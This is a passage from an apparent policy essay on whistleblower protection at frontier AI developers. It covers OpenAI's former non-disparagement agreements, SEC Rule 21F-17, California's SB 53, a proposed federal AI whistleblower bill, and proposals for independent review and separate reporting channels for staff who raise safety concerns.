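The threat of losing shares can deter sabotage, but OpenAI used it to deter criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested shares. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed.

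Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He later told reporters that the equity had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up so much to keep the right to speak, and an employee who signed could not easily warn the public later about a safety failure.

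Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then told former staff that it would not do so, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because OpenAI had no reason to take equity from anyone who didn't speak out.

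### What the law protects

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to unlisted companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate similar terms in the company's agreements. The rule would help an employee who thought the company had misled investors about a model's dangers, but a dangerous model is not in itself a securities offence.

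SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, addresses the problem more directly. Since January 2026 it has barred developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. "Catastrophe" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects these staff when they report breaches of the law itself. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

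The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list outside groups such as METR. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify if they met the law's test for danger, but his messages to Greenblatt probably would not. Engineers who do not handle safety incidents must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

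Privacy law restricts monitoring less than staff might expect. California generally bars employers from asking to see personal messages, but allows it when they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. That exception may have made OpenAI's phone checks lawful, depending on what investigators looked at. Larger companies in the state must also tell staff what personal information they collect. Federal labour law protects non-supervisory staff who act together over pay or working conditions, and can forbid employers from spying on them for doing so. It less clearly protects staff who protest about a model's danger to the public.

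No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers, as far as public reports show. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and two House members introduced a matching bill. The act would protect staff who report public safety dangers, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. A separate draft that Anthropic circulated would override most of the main state AI laws, according to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower protections, staff could have fewer rights than they do now.

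### Independent review and separate channels

A company that suspects sabotage cannot wait weeks to act, but it can suspend an employee's access within minutes and keep paying them while it investigates. This protects the training run without deciding that the employee is guilty. An innocent employee loses some working time and probably some goodwill, but these are easier to restore than a career damaged by dismissal.

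Someone outside the employee's chain of command, such as a board committee or an outside lawyer, should then review the evidence and have the power to reject a dismissal. A manager whom the employee has criticised should have no vote. The employee should receive the allegation in writing and have a chance to answer it. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, and the three wrote that nobody had asked them about a rumoured allegation over a board memo. If investigators need to see a personal phone, an outside examiner could extract only the relevant messages.

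In the invented example, nine people remained under suspicion after the second check. If three reviewers each spent five days on every case, the reviews would take 135 working days in total, less than one person's working year. A large AI developer can easily spare that much staff time.

Reports of safety problems should go through a channel that the leak investigators do not run and cannot read. Otherwise a person who reports a falsified test may reasonably fear becoming a suspect. Staff also need a second channel, perhaps to a board member, for complaints about whoever runs the main one. The main channel can also take reports of suspected sabotage if the people who receive them check the evidence before naming anyone to security staff.

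Clear rules on outside contacts would prevent some disputes. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. This still leaves room for argument, but employees know that sharing is the default. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for similar clarity.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to place assessors inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on their access. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and that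 it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is a useful safeguard against suppression. But an engineer who suspects that a colleague or manager has falsified a safety test may not want OpenAI to know who raised the concern, and the approved list is a serious obstacle for that engineer. A confidential first conversation with an assessor, limited to the suspected falsification and excluding model designs, would protect the engineer without exposing the company's most valuable secrets.
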